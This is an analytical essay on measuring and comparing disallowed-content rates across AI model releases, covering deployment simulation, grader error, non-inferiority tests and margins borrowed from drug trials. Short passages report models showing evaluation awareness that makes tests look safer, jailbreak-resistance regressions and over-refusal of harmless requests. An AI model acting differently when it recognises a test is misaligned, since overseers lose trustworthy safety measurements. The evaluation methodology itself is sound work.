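A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that comparing two simulations is more accurate than relying on the level from one. Across the nine categories in the table, the simulated level for GPT-5.4 was off by a median factor of about 1.5, while the simulated change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was off by a median factor of about 1.25. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise, especially for extremism, where GPT-5.2 had only a handful of violations. Still, an error of 25% is larger than many margins a developer might want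 to set.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They regard much of this as an engineering problem, and OpenAI reported progress in July. It simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and found a median error of 1.2 compared with the live rates. This figure measures only the realism of the environment, because the model and the conversations were the same on both sides. It is not the accuracy of the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears beside it. A forecast for a new model can also be wrong because users ask different things once the model is out. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making it.

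Users' behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. For the typical category, the researchers found more variation within the life of one release than between neighbouring releases, although part of that variation came from OpenAI's edits to the system prompt. If a developer compares a candidate's rate this month with the incumbent's rate last winter, the difference may reflect seasonal changes in user behaviour.

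Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so they can use only a weaker form of the method. When the researchers tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

No version of the method works for very rare harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of a million. For the most serious categories of harm, a developer has to rely on hard prompts and red-teaming, which can find failures but can't measure how often they occur.

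### Rates with and without the filters

The disallowed-content rate can be measured at the model level, which covers what the model writes before any filter acts, or at the system level, which covers only what reaches the user. OpenAI's simulations and hard-prompt tests are both model-level, and in the GPT-5.4 card the company expected the rate in its product to be lower.

Two models can rank differently on the rate of violations they write and the rate that reaches users. Suppose model A writes 50 violations per 100,000 responses and the filter stops 80% of them, so 10 reach users. Model B writes only 45, but they are subtler and the same filter stops 70%, so 13.5 reach users. Model B then exposes users to more violations even though it writes fewer. This could happen if the developer tuned the filter on A's output.

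Measuring the model alone is useful because a strong filter can conceal a fault in the model until somebody weakens the filter or finds a way round it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety results both before and after their protective measures. In its tests, GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge of chemistry relevant to weapons, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Measuring only knowledge or only compliance would therefore have missed part of the risk.

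Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted users. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, so the results do not show what a Fable user would receive in those two fields.

When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers it. Help Net Security reports that in version 5.2 this model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A system-level disallowed-content rate for Fable would have to include the older models' answers. In early testing, version 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, which would mean that most of the blocks that disappeared had been mistakes. Checking this requires grading a sample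 of what now gets through, because the number of blocks would also fall if the filters missed more harmful requests.

### What Anthropic, Google and outside testers publish

Anthropic's main figure for disallowed content is the harmless response rate, the share of acceptable responses to requests that violate its usage policy. Subtracting this figure from 100% gives a disallowed-content rate on a standard set of requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29 points) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43) for Claude Opus 4. The gap of 1.49 points is nearly three times the combined uncertainty of about 0.52, so chance is unlikely to explain it, whether the error bars are standard errors or 95% intervals. Opus 4.1 scored 99.06% with extended thinking, Anthropic's term for longer reasoning before an answer, and 98.45% without it, though those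 error bars overlap.

Later models score so high on this test that it does little to distinguish between them. A commentary on LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, reports a score of 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. It describes refusals of harmless requests as the real test now. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of these requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic also tests conversations of several turns. Results can differ by topic and type of test, and a single average would hide most of these differences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of questions about illegal substances.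 When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work most often.

Google's statement that Gemini 4 Argon met its launch thresholds includes no rate or error bar, so outsiders can't use it as a baseline for the next Gemini model.

An outside tester can apply one procedure to every company's models. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which it describes in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse when users apply common adversarial techniques. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

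The index is a weighted sum of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. Refusals have more weight, but more help with harmless requests can still make up for weaker refusals. Suppose the index were an average with 70% of the weight on refusals. A new version that refused 95% of harmful requests instead of 97%, but answered 96% of harmless ones instead of 90%, would score 95.3, up from 94.9. A developer who wants a guardrail metric should therefore use the refusal rate by itself. Scale AI's FORTRESS test, the basis of one part of the index, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart. It ranks models by a risk score and reports the over-refusal score separately.

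Comparisons within the index also mix the two levels of measurement. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This imitates what a motivated attacker would face in each case. But if a proprietary model scores higher than an open one, the filters may account for the advantage.

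### What grader errors do to a rate

All these rates depend on a grader, and graders make mistakes. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, by the industry consortium MLCommons, lists grader errors among the sources of "substantial uncertainty" in its safety tests, along with the choice of prompts and the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags wrongly. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the configuration's true violation rate is 0.05%, then 50 of every 100,000 responses break the policy and the grader catches 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,950 acceptable responses, so about 69% of its 145 flags are false.

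Suppose the candidate's true rate is twice as high, at 0.1%. The grader catches 90 violations and again adds about 100 false flags, so the total rises from 145 to 190, or by about 31%. With a margin that allowed a 50% increase, the candidate would appear to be well within the limit even though its true rate had doubled. The false flags therefore make a developer more likely to miss a difference when testing for one, and more likely to pass a worse candidate when testing for non-inferiority.

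Simple algebra removes the error if the developer knows the grader's two numbers. Let r be the true rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of responses flagged. Then

p = s × r + f × (1 − r), and so r = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example, the correction recovers a true rate of (0.00145 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.0005. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

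When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the corrected rate a lot. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1% but the developer assumes 0.12%, the corrected rate drops from 50 per 100,000 to 28. If the developer assumes 0.15%, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check about 96,000 acceptable responses. Even when the developer knows both of the grader's error rates exactly, false flags add noise, so it needs about 3.6 times as many graded responses as it would with a perfect grader to get the same precision.

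The correction also assumes that the developer uses the right error rates for each configuration. A candidate with a blunter style might get more false flags. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% for the incumbent and 0.12% for the candidate, two equally safe configurations would appear to differ by 14%. This kind of error can also hide a real deterioration, and grading more responses does not remove it.

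When the grader has the same error rates on both configurations, grading distorts the absolute difference much less than the ratio. In the example, the true rate rises by 50 per 100,000 and the flagged rate by 45. Deployment simulation tends to preserve the ratio and distort the difference. A developer who uses both a grader and deployment simulation has to consider both distortions before stating a limit as a difference or a ratio.

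OpenAI's graders must have a lower false-positive rate than the one in the example, at least on ordinary traffic. For extremism, Williams and colleagues report only 4.6 flags per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, so even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.005%. But half of the flags, or nearly all of them, could still be mistakes. If half are, a doubling of the true rate would appear as a rise of only 50%. Validating the forecasts can't reveal such mistakes, because the researchers applied the same graders to the simulated and live replies, and a mistake common to both would leave the forecast looking accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

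False flags are less of a problem on challenge sets. If the true rate were 10%, about 1% of the same grader's flags would be false, and a doubling of the true rate would appear as a 99% rise. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, which is doubtful because an acceptable answer to a hard prompt often resembles a violation.

The easiest remedy is probably to have people check every flagged response. In the example, they would read 145 responses for the incumbent and 190 for the candidate, and find 45 and 90 real violations, so the doubling would be visible again. The violations the grader missed are much harder to find. The incumbent has 5 of them among nearly 100,000 unflagged responses, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 on average to find one.

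## Why "no significant difference" does not show non-inferiority

Suppose a developer with a perfect grader labels 100,000 ordinary responses from each configuration and finds 50 violations for A, the incumbent, and 55 for B, the candidate. The p-value for the difference is about 0.70, far from significant, and the developer might well report that B is "on par" with A. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 fewer violations per 100,000 to about 25 more, so B could be safer than A or could violate the policy about 50% more often. If the developer had set a limit beforehand of 12.5 extra violations per 100,000 (a quarter of A's rate), this sample would not show that B is within it.

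When violations are rare, each sample has 100,000 responses, and rates are per 100,000, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is roughly the square root of the total number of violations. Here that is √105, or about 10.2, so the interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 10.2.

### Four hypotheses and one interval

Let δ be B's true violation rate minus A's, let M be the margin, and let L and U be the lower and upper limits of a 95% confidence interval for δ. The table lists four null hypotheses a developer could test and shows when the interval rejects each one.

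| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim if the data reject it | Condition on the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | δ = 0 | The rates differ | L > 0 or U < 0 |
| Non-inferiority | δ ≥ M | B is not worse by M or more | U < M |
| Equivalence | δ ≤ −M or δ ≥ M | The rates differ by less than M either way | L > −M and U < M |
| Superiority | δ ≥ 0 | B has the lower rate | U < 0 |

Only the upper end of the interval matters for non-inferiority, so a developer who uses a 95% interval will wrongly find a candidate non-inferior at most about 2.5% of the time. Statisticians usually test equivalence with a 90% interval, which allows a 5% error rate, so the condition in the table is a little stricter than usual.

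The next table applies these conditions with a margin of 12.5 per 100,000. In the first four rows, B's observed rate is 10% above A's and only the sample size changes. The last row shows a different candidate with a lower rate than A. A "no" means that the data do not establish the claim, not that they refute it.

| Responses graded from each | Violations, A and B | 95% interval for δ, per 100,000 | Different? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | Superior? |
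|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 and 11 | −40 to 50 | no | no | no | no |
| 100,000 | 50 and 55 | −15 to 25 | no | no | no | no |
| 1,000,000 | 500 and 550 | −1.4 to 11.4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000 and 1,100 | 0.5 to 9.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1,000,000 | 500 and 430 | −13.0 to −1.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |

With two million responses from each, B is significantly worse than A and also non-inferior to it. Both can be true because "non-inferior" is a technical term for "not worse by more than we agreed to tolerate". The developer in that row knows that B produces more violations and that the increase is below 12.5. With 100,000 responses, the developer knows neither of these things, and "no significant difference" reflects only that lack of knowledge.

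### Which mistakes each rule allows

Suppose a developer releases a candidate unless a two-sided test at a threshold of 0.1 finds it significantly worse. Model A's true rate is 50 per 100,000 and candidate B's is 62.5, right at the non-inferiority margin. With 100,000 graded responses from each, the test would miss the increase about two times in three, and the developer would release B.

The developer could improve B's chances of passing by testing fewer responses. With 10,000 responses from each configuration, a Fisher exact test at the same threshold would miss even a doubling of the rate, from 50 to 100 per 100,000, nearly three-quarters of the time. Even an honest team that is short of time will grade fewer responses, find fewer significant regressions and conclude that its candidates are fine.

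A non-inferiority test gives developers a reason to use large samples. A candidate right at the margin passes about 2.5% of the time whatever the sample size, but a candidate better than the margin is less likely to pass when the sample is small. If B is exactly as safe as A, it passes only about 24% of the time with 100,000 responses from each, whereas a rule that requires only "no significant difference" would release it about 95% of the time. At this sample size, however, that rule would also release most candidates at the margin. The developer can make a safe candidate more likely to pass the non-inferiority test by grading more responses or, less comfortably, by tolerating a larger increase in the disallowed-content rate.

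A failed non-inferiority test doesn't show that a candidate is unsafe either. In the example with 50 and 55 violations, the developer does not yet know whether the candidate is non-inferior. It could keep the incumbent in service while it grades more responses.

### The origin in drug trials

Medical researchers ran into this problem decades earlier. *The Importance of Beta, the Type II Error and Sample Size in the Design and Interpretation of the Randomized Control Trial* (Freiman et al., 1978) reexamined 71 trials that had found no significant benefit from a treatment. Fifty of them had a more than 10% chance of missing even a 50% improvement. Doctors may have dropped some useful treatments because the trials were too small.

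The opposite mistake became more pressing as effective drugs accumulated. Researchers can test the first drug for a serious illness against a placebo, but once a drug is known to save lives, they usually can't ethically withhold it. They instead compare the new drug with the existing one, called the active comparator. The new drug is often no more effective but costs less, has milder side effects or is easier to take. Its maker then wants to show that it isn't much less effective than the existing drug. A small trial that finds no significant difference is the easiest way to appear to show this, but also the least reliable, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

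*"Proving the Null Hypothesis" in Clinical Trials* (Blackwelder, 1982) sets out the remedy of making inferiority the null hypothesis, so that the data have to contradict it to show non-inferiority.

*A Comparison of Continuous Infusion of Alteplase with Double-Bolus Administration for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (COBALT Investigators, 1997) reports a trial in which 7,169 heart-attack patients received a clot-dissolving drug either as the usual infusion or as two quick injections, which are more convenient. Within 30 days, 7.53% of the infusion group and 7.98% of the injection group had died. The difference of about 0.44 percentage points was not close to significant. But the investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.4 points, and the upper confidence limit for the difference was 1.49 points, so they did not claim that the injections were as good. If they had tested only for a difference,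 doctors might have adopted a method that could have killed more than one extra patient in every hundred.

In a model release, the incumbent configuration is the active comparator, and a cheaper candidate corresponds to the more convenient injection. Unlike doctors, developers can give both configurations the same prompts as often as they like, and a bad answer in an offline test harms nobody. They therefore have less excuse for small samples, at least where violations are common enough to count.

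### What OpenAI compared for GPT-5.6

The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 is the clearest published case of a developer applying a significance test to disallowed-content rates. OpenAI compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and ran a two-sided Fisher exact test on the difference in each category. With the total number of violations held fixed, the p-value is the probability that chance would divide them between the two models at least as unevenly as in the data, if both had the same true rate. If 120 violations split 50 to 70 between two samples of 100,000 replies, the p-value is about 0.08. The test suits rare violations because it does not rely on approximations that fail when counts are small.

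OpenAI set the threshold at 0.1 and did not correct for multiple comparisons. With ten unchanged categories, a developer should expect up to one false alarm on average at that threshold. A correction would reduce false alarms by making the threshold stricter for each category, but it would also hide more real regressions. Leaving it out was therefore reasonable for a test used as an alarm, as was using 0.1 instead of the more common 0.05.

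Two categories crossed the threshold. The rate of disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate of disallowed responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Overall, OpenAI predicted about as many violations from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. It judged that the rate for sexual content was still low and met its safety bar, but it did not give a number for that bar.

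OpenAI's description of the test does not give the number of replies, but the result allows a rough estimate. A rise from 50 to 70 per 100,000 is significant at the 0.1 level only with about 90,000 or more replies from each model, assuming equal samples and independent replies. With 100,000 replies from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sexual content would run from a decrease of about 1 to an increase of about 41 per 100,000. At a threshold of 0.05, the same rise would not be significant, even though the interval would include an increase of 80%.

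The categories that did not cross the threshold are harder to interpret. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the figure for GPT-5.5 had been the same, again with 100,000 replies from each model, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 8 violations per 100,000 in either direction. The test could easily have missed a near doubling of harassment. In rare categories, then, "no significant change" is very weak evidence that the model did not get worse.

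The test therefore gives some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol writes more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and less disallowed content about mental health, although either result could be a false alarm. It does not establish that the other categories stayed the same, so it would be a mistake to assume that none of them got worse. OpenAI did not claim otherwise. It said that it used the test to pick out changes unlikely to be noise, and a difference test is the right tool for that.

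A non-inferiority test on the same replies would need little extra work. Before running the simulation, OpenAI would state the largest increase it would accept in each category. It would then report whether the upper confidence limit was below that margin. With 100,000 replies, sexual content would pass only if the margin were above 41 per 100,000. Harassment might also fail, just because the sample was too small. Even without a margin, publishing the upper limits would let readers compare them with the increase they considered tolerable.

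Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI comes closer to treating non-significance as reassurance. It found the GPT-5.6 models generally on par with their predecessors on prompts that combine text and images, and added that "Minor regressions are not statistically significant." If there were few prompts, a regression that was minor in the sample could still be large in reality. A confidence interval would have shown whether a large regression was still possible.

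The check on the simulation itself has a similar weakness. When OpenAI compared the simulated and live rates for GPT-5.5, it drew a funnel showing where about 90% of the errors would fall if the simulation were perfect and only chance separated the two rates. Most of the errors were consistent with chance, and the larger ones were concentrated in the rarer categories, where the funnel is widest. With 100,000 replies on each side and a rate of 8.6 per 100,000, the simulated rate could be off by a factor of about 2.2 and still fall inside the funnel. A developer who wants to rely on the simulation for a tight margin also needs to know how large an error the data rule out.

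OpenAI already tests earlier models again alongside the new one, as a good drug trial would do with its comparison treatment. It warns readers not to compare the results with scores from older system cards, because its policies, graders and data change over time. Because of those changes, a non-inferiority test against last year's published score would provide very little evidence about whether the new model is worse.

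### Tests that are too easy to fail

A non-inferiority test can also go wrong with a large sample if the trial lacks assay sensitivity. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline by the International Conference on Harmonisation, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Many antidepressant trials fail to distinguish drugs that are known to work from a placebo, so a trial that finds two antidepressants equally good may only have failed to detect either drug's effect.

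If patients skip their pills or doctors record the results badly, a trial comparing a new drug with placebo is more likely to miss a real benefit. In a non-inferiority trial, the same carelessness makes the two groups look more alike, which is what the drug's maker hopes to show.

For language models, the most common form of this problem is a saturated test. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 plainly harmful requests to the incumbent and the candidate, and each model fails once. The observed difference is zero and the upper confidence limit is about 0.05 percentage points, so the candidate passes with a margin of 0.1 points. The statistics are sound, but nearly every current model would pass this test, including one that fails twice as often as the incumbent on subtler requests.

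No model failed any of OpenAI's hard prompts for extremism, even though the live rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would probably have looked non-inferior however many prompts of that kind OpenAI had used. The hard prompts in other categories did produce failures, so a prompt set can be sensitive to changes in harassment but not in extremism.

A similar problem arises when models recognise tests, especially if the candidate does so more often than the incumbent, because the candidate will then look safer by comparison. This may be happening with recent releases. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and expects test results to become more misleading over time.

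In a September 2026 revision of the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The statement is about its alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour such as ignoring restrictions, but the same caution applies to tests for disallowed content.

Drug researchers can check a trial's assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect a real difference between treatments, by adding a placebo group where that is ethical. If the trial can't distinguish the established drug from the placebo, they don't trust its finding that the new drug is as good. A developer could similarly include a configuration known to be worse, such as an old model or one with part of its safety training removed, and check that the test identifies it as worse.

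A very bad control would show little about the test's sensitivity, since even an easy test can detect a model that complies with everything. The control should be worse than the incumbent by about the margin, and a developer could build one by mixing two models. If the incumbent has 50 violations per 100,000 requests and an older model has 100, sending a random quarter of requests to the older model gives a true rate of 62.5. A developer should not use a test to enforce a margin of 12.5 if it cannot distinguish this mixture from the incumbent. However, the developer has to know the older model's rate in ordinary use, and the older model may fail in cruder ways than the candidate would.

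### OpenAI's cards after July

OpenAI's testing has changed since the GPT-5.6 card, but there is little sign that it has moved to non-inferiority tests. In August, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, which it said represented the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. This makes the safety comparison more relevant to the typical user, but the findings don't cover higher reasoning settings, where violation rates could be higher or lower.

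The July card had a chapter on deployment simulation alongside the challenging prompts, but OpenAI lists no such chapter in its October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI may have reported the simulation elsewhere, or left it out because the update was small. If challenging prompts are now the main comparison again, readers no longer have an estimate of how many more violating responses ordinary users would receive.

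OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. A non-inferiority claim for a smaller model needs a comparison with the configuration its users had before, which may not be the flagship. A weaker comparator would make the test easier to pass, while a much safer one could block a release that improved things for the people affected.

The results reported for November's models are mostly directions of change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and a separate version for everyday conversation followed in ChatGPT on 23 November. *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek, reports that this version did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful prompts that combine text and images, except for a small drop on extremism. The new version also refused legitimate requests slightly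 more often in tests on hard prompts. "Small" and "slightly" describe the sample, and the true drop on extremism could be zero or several times larger than the observed one. These accounts give too little statistical detail to show whether OpenAI still uses a Fisher test with a threshold of 0.1, but they mention no non-inferiority margin.

In the GPT-6.2 release, OpenAI saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and then adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models for high-risk requests. The earlier comparison therefore no longer describes the models users get. The developer has to test the adjusted models again, preferably on prompts it didn't use to make the adjustment, because a fix tuned to the old prompts will work better on those prompts than on others.

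## How the margin is chosen

In the earlier examples, the margin of 12.5 violations per 100,000 was a quarter of configuration A's rate. A developer needs a better reason for choosing a margin, because it can decide the outcome of the test. In the example where A produced 500 violations in a million responses and B produced 550 in another million, the upper confidence limit for the increase was 11.4 per 100,000. B passed with a margin of 12.5 but would have failed with a margin of 10.

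### Differences and ratios

An absolute margin limits the difference between the two rates, for example to 12.5 more violations per 100,000. A relative margin limits their ratio, for example by capping the candidate's rate at 1.25 times the incumbent's. At A's rate of 50 per 100,000, both margins allow up to 62.5. At other rates, the two limits can differ greatly. The table applies both margins to A, to some of GPT-5.2's live rates and to GPT-5.4's rate on hard prompts about harassment.

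| Category | Incumbent's rate per 100,000 | Highest rate with a margin of 12.5 | Highest rate with a margin of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 17.5 | 6.3 |
| Configuration A | 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 101.2 | 110.9 |
| Harassment, hard prompts | 21,000 | 21,012.5 | 26,250 |

For extremism, the absolute margin would let the rate rise nearly seventeenfold. The relative margin allows only 0.2 more violations per 100,000 responses, and for an equally safe candidate to have an 80% chance of passing, the developer would have to grade about 31 million responses from each configuration. On the hard prompts, the absolute margin is about 0.0125 percentage points, which is too small to test with any realistic challenge set, while the relative margin allows an increase of more than 5 points.

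A developer can combine relative and absolute margins. It might allow an increase of up to 25%, capped at 12.5 per 100,000, and accept any increase below 1 per 100,000 regardless of the percentage. The rate for extremism could then more than double, from 0.8 to nearly 1.8 per 100,000. Accepting these small increases suits mild categories better than serious ones, because the threshold is based on what is practical to measure.

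A relative margin should apply to the violation rate, not the share of safe responses. If A's safe share is 99.95%, a 1% fall in that share would raise violations from 50 to about 1,050 per 100,000 responses.

The choice of margin also depends on how the rates are measured. Deployment simulation distorts differences between rates more than ratios, while a grader's false flags distort ratios more. Having people check the flagged replies and then applying a relative margin avoids much of both problems.

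### The two-step method for drugs

*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2016) describes a standard way to choose the margin in drug trials. Researchers first use evidence to estimate how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, and call that effect M1. They then make a clinical judgement about how much of that effect it would be acceptable for patients to lose. This amount, called M2, is usually smaller than M1.

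Suppose past trials found that a drug prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 7. A cautious researcher takes the lower limit, 3, as M1. If doctors insist on keeping at least half of that effect, M2 is 1.5. A new drug then passes if the upper confidence limit for its extra deaths is below 1.5 per 100. Statisticians call this the fixed-margin method, or the two-confidence-interval method because it uses one interval for the old trials and another for the new trial. *The fixed margin method or the two confidence interval method* (2014), a post on a biostatistics blog, recommends pooling the old trials in a meta-analysis when there are several.

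The new trial has no placebo group, so the researchers have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did before. If they set a margin of 10 but the old drug's true effect in the new trial is less than 10, a drug that does nothing could pass the test. This is why the FDA favours caution both in choosing the margin and in testing against it.

The drug lobby PhRMA complained that FDA's 2010 draft guidance treated M1 as a fixed, known constant, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of M2 subjective and probably often poorly understood. It preferred to require only that the new drug have some effect, which is all that a placebo-controlled trial has to show. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA did not redefine M2 in the final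 version.

### A model without safety training as the zero point

For a language model, the natural counterpart of a placebo is the same model without safety training. A developer that has such a version can run it on the test prompts alongside the incumbent and the candidate, and so measure M1 directly instead of assuming an old estimate still holds. Drug researchers often can't do this with a placebo.

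The second step can produce too large a margin. Suppose the untrained version breaks the policy in 2,000 of every 100,000 ordinary responses and the incumbent in 50, so safety training prevents 1,950 violations. If the developer required a candidate to keep half of that effect, the margin would be 975, and a candidate with 1,025 violations per 100,000, more than 20 times the incumbent's rate, could pass. To get a margin of 12.5, the developer would have to require about 99.4% of the effect, and it would need some other reason for choosing that figure.

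In the drug example, half of M1 was 1.5 deaths per 100 patients, and 10 in 100 still died, so the margin allowed deaths to rise by 15%. Safety training prevents far more violations than it leaves, so a margin equal to even a small share of its effect would be large compared with the current violation rate. EFSPI's simpler requirement would be even weaker, because almost any candidate is safer than a model with no safety training.

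The zero point is also hard to define. xAI (2025) reports that its Grok models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data. The developer would have to decide whether to also remove that tendency, the system prompt or the filters, and each choice gives a different M1.

FDA and model developers also use non-inferiority tests for different purposes. FDA uses them to establish that a new drug works, and warns that a non-inferior drug may be much less effective than the old one. A developer wants to know whether a new model will leave users worse off than they are now. FDA's guidance also doesn't cover how to evaluate a drug's safety, and the disallowed-content rate is more like a rate of side effects than a measure of benefit.

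The previous incumbent could be a more useful zero point. If the last release cut violations from 80 to 50 per 100,000, a developer that wanted to keep at least half of that gain would set a margin of 15 per 100,000. This method gives a margin of a sensible size, but it works only when the last release reduced violations. The separation of evidence from judgement also carries over, because a developer can state the gain it measured and then, separately, how much of that gain users could acceptably lose.

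### Working back from harm

A developer can instead start from the number of extra violations that a margin would allow. If the current rate is 50 per 100,000 responses, a 25% margin allows up to 12.5 more per 100,000, or 125,000 more a day on a service that gives a billion responses a day. The actual increase would usually be smaller, because a candidate right at the margin rarely passes a proper test.

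Most violating responses probably injure nobody, so the developer also needs to estimate how many do. Let N be the number of responses per day, h the share of violating responses that lead to a real injury, and H the largest number of additional injuries per day that the developer would accept. The margin is then

M = H / (N × h).

If N is a billion, h is 1 in 10,000 and H is 5, the margin is 5 per 100,000, which is 10% of A's rate. The margin would be 1% of A's rate if h were 1 in 1,000, and 100% if h were 1 in 100,000, in which case the developer could let violations double. For most categories, nobody knows h precisely enough to choose among these values. Some information in a violating response is also available elsewhere, so the injury might have happened anyway.

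The calculation is still useful because it requires the developer to state assumptions that others can dispute, which a bare figure of 25% does not. A safety researcher who thinks h is ten times higher can explain why, and everyone can see how the margin would change.

H should depend on the benefits that releases usually bring to users, such as fewer medical errors or a lower price, and not on how attractive the current candidate is. If a high quality score could widen the margin, the limit would again become one term in a weighted score.

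### Severity, traffic and measurement noise

Severity is the best reason for giving categories different margins. Suppose a developer judges that a response encouraging self-harm does as much damage as ten gory descriptions. A margin of 12.5 per 100,000 for gore then allows as much added harm as a margin of 1.25 for self-harm. GPT-5.2's live rates were 11.4 for gore and 5.0 for self-harm, so with these margins gore could more than double while self-harm could rise by a quarter. Users may dislike seeing twice as much gore even if the harm is small, so the developer can also limit the relative increase.

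Traffic is a more debatable reason for a tighter margin. A margin that allows 125 extra violating responses a day on a service that gives a million responses a day allows 125,000 on one that gives a billion. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of advanced models, lists the number of users among the sources of large-scale risk. If a developer fixes the total number of extra violations, the margin has to shrink as the service grows. But with the same margin, each user faces the same risk on both services, and the larger service helps more people. The argument for a tighter margin is stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, who get none of the benefits, or when a few cases would be disastrous. A large service can also test against a tighter margin more easily, because it has more conversations to sample.

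Measurement noise is a poor reason for choosing a margin. If the developer grades 10,000 responses from each configuration, an equally safe candidate at A's rate has an 80% chance of passing only if the margin is about 90 per 100,000, which would let the rate nearly triple. With 100,000 responses the margin would have to be about 28, allowing a 56% increase, and with a million it would have to be about 9, allowing an 18% increase. A given increase does the same harm to users however many responses the developer grades, yet the developer that graded the fewest would get the loosest limit.

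A worse configuration raises a category's average live rate for as long as it stays in service, while ordinary monthly variation moves the rate both up and down. This weakens even the better argument from noise, which is that users might hardly notice a 10% increase if the rate already moves by 20% from month to month under one configuration.

Noise should affect how many responses a developer grades. If the sample is too small for the margin that harm justifies, the developer can grade more responses or admit that it can't test that category this way. In its pilot simulation for GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked only for "very significant increases" and didn't say how large those were, so readers cannot tell whether it based its tolerance on harm or on noise.

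### AILuminate's grades

None of the best-known published thresholds for language models is a margin for deciding whether a new model can replace the current one. The consortium MLCommons, for example, grades systems with AILuminate, a safety test that uses prompts designed to draw out harmful responses in 12 categories.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference system |
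| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of responses |

MLCommons uses a composite reference system made from the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that are safest on the test. "Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small models that anyone can download. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) notes that the grades measure relative rather than absolute safety. If MLCommons switched to safer reference models, an unchanged system could get a lower grade.

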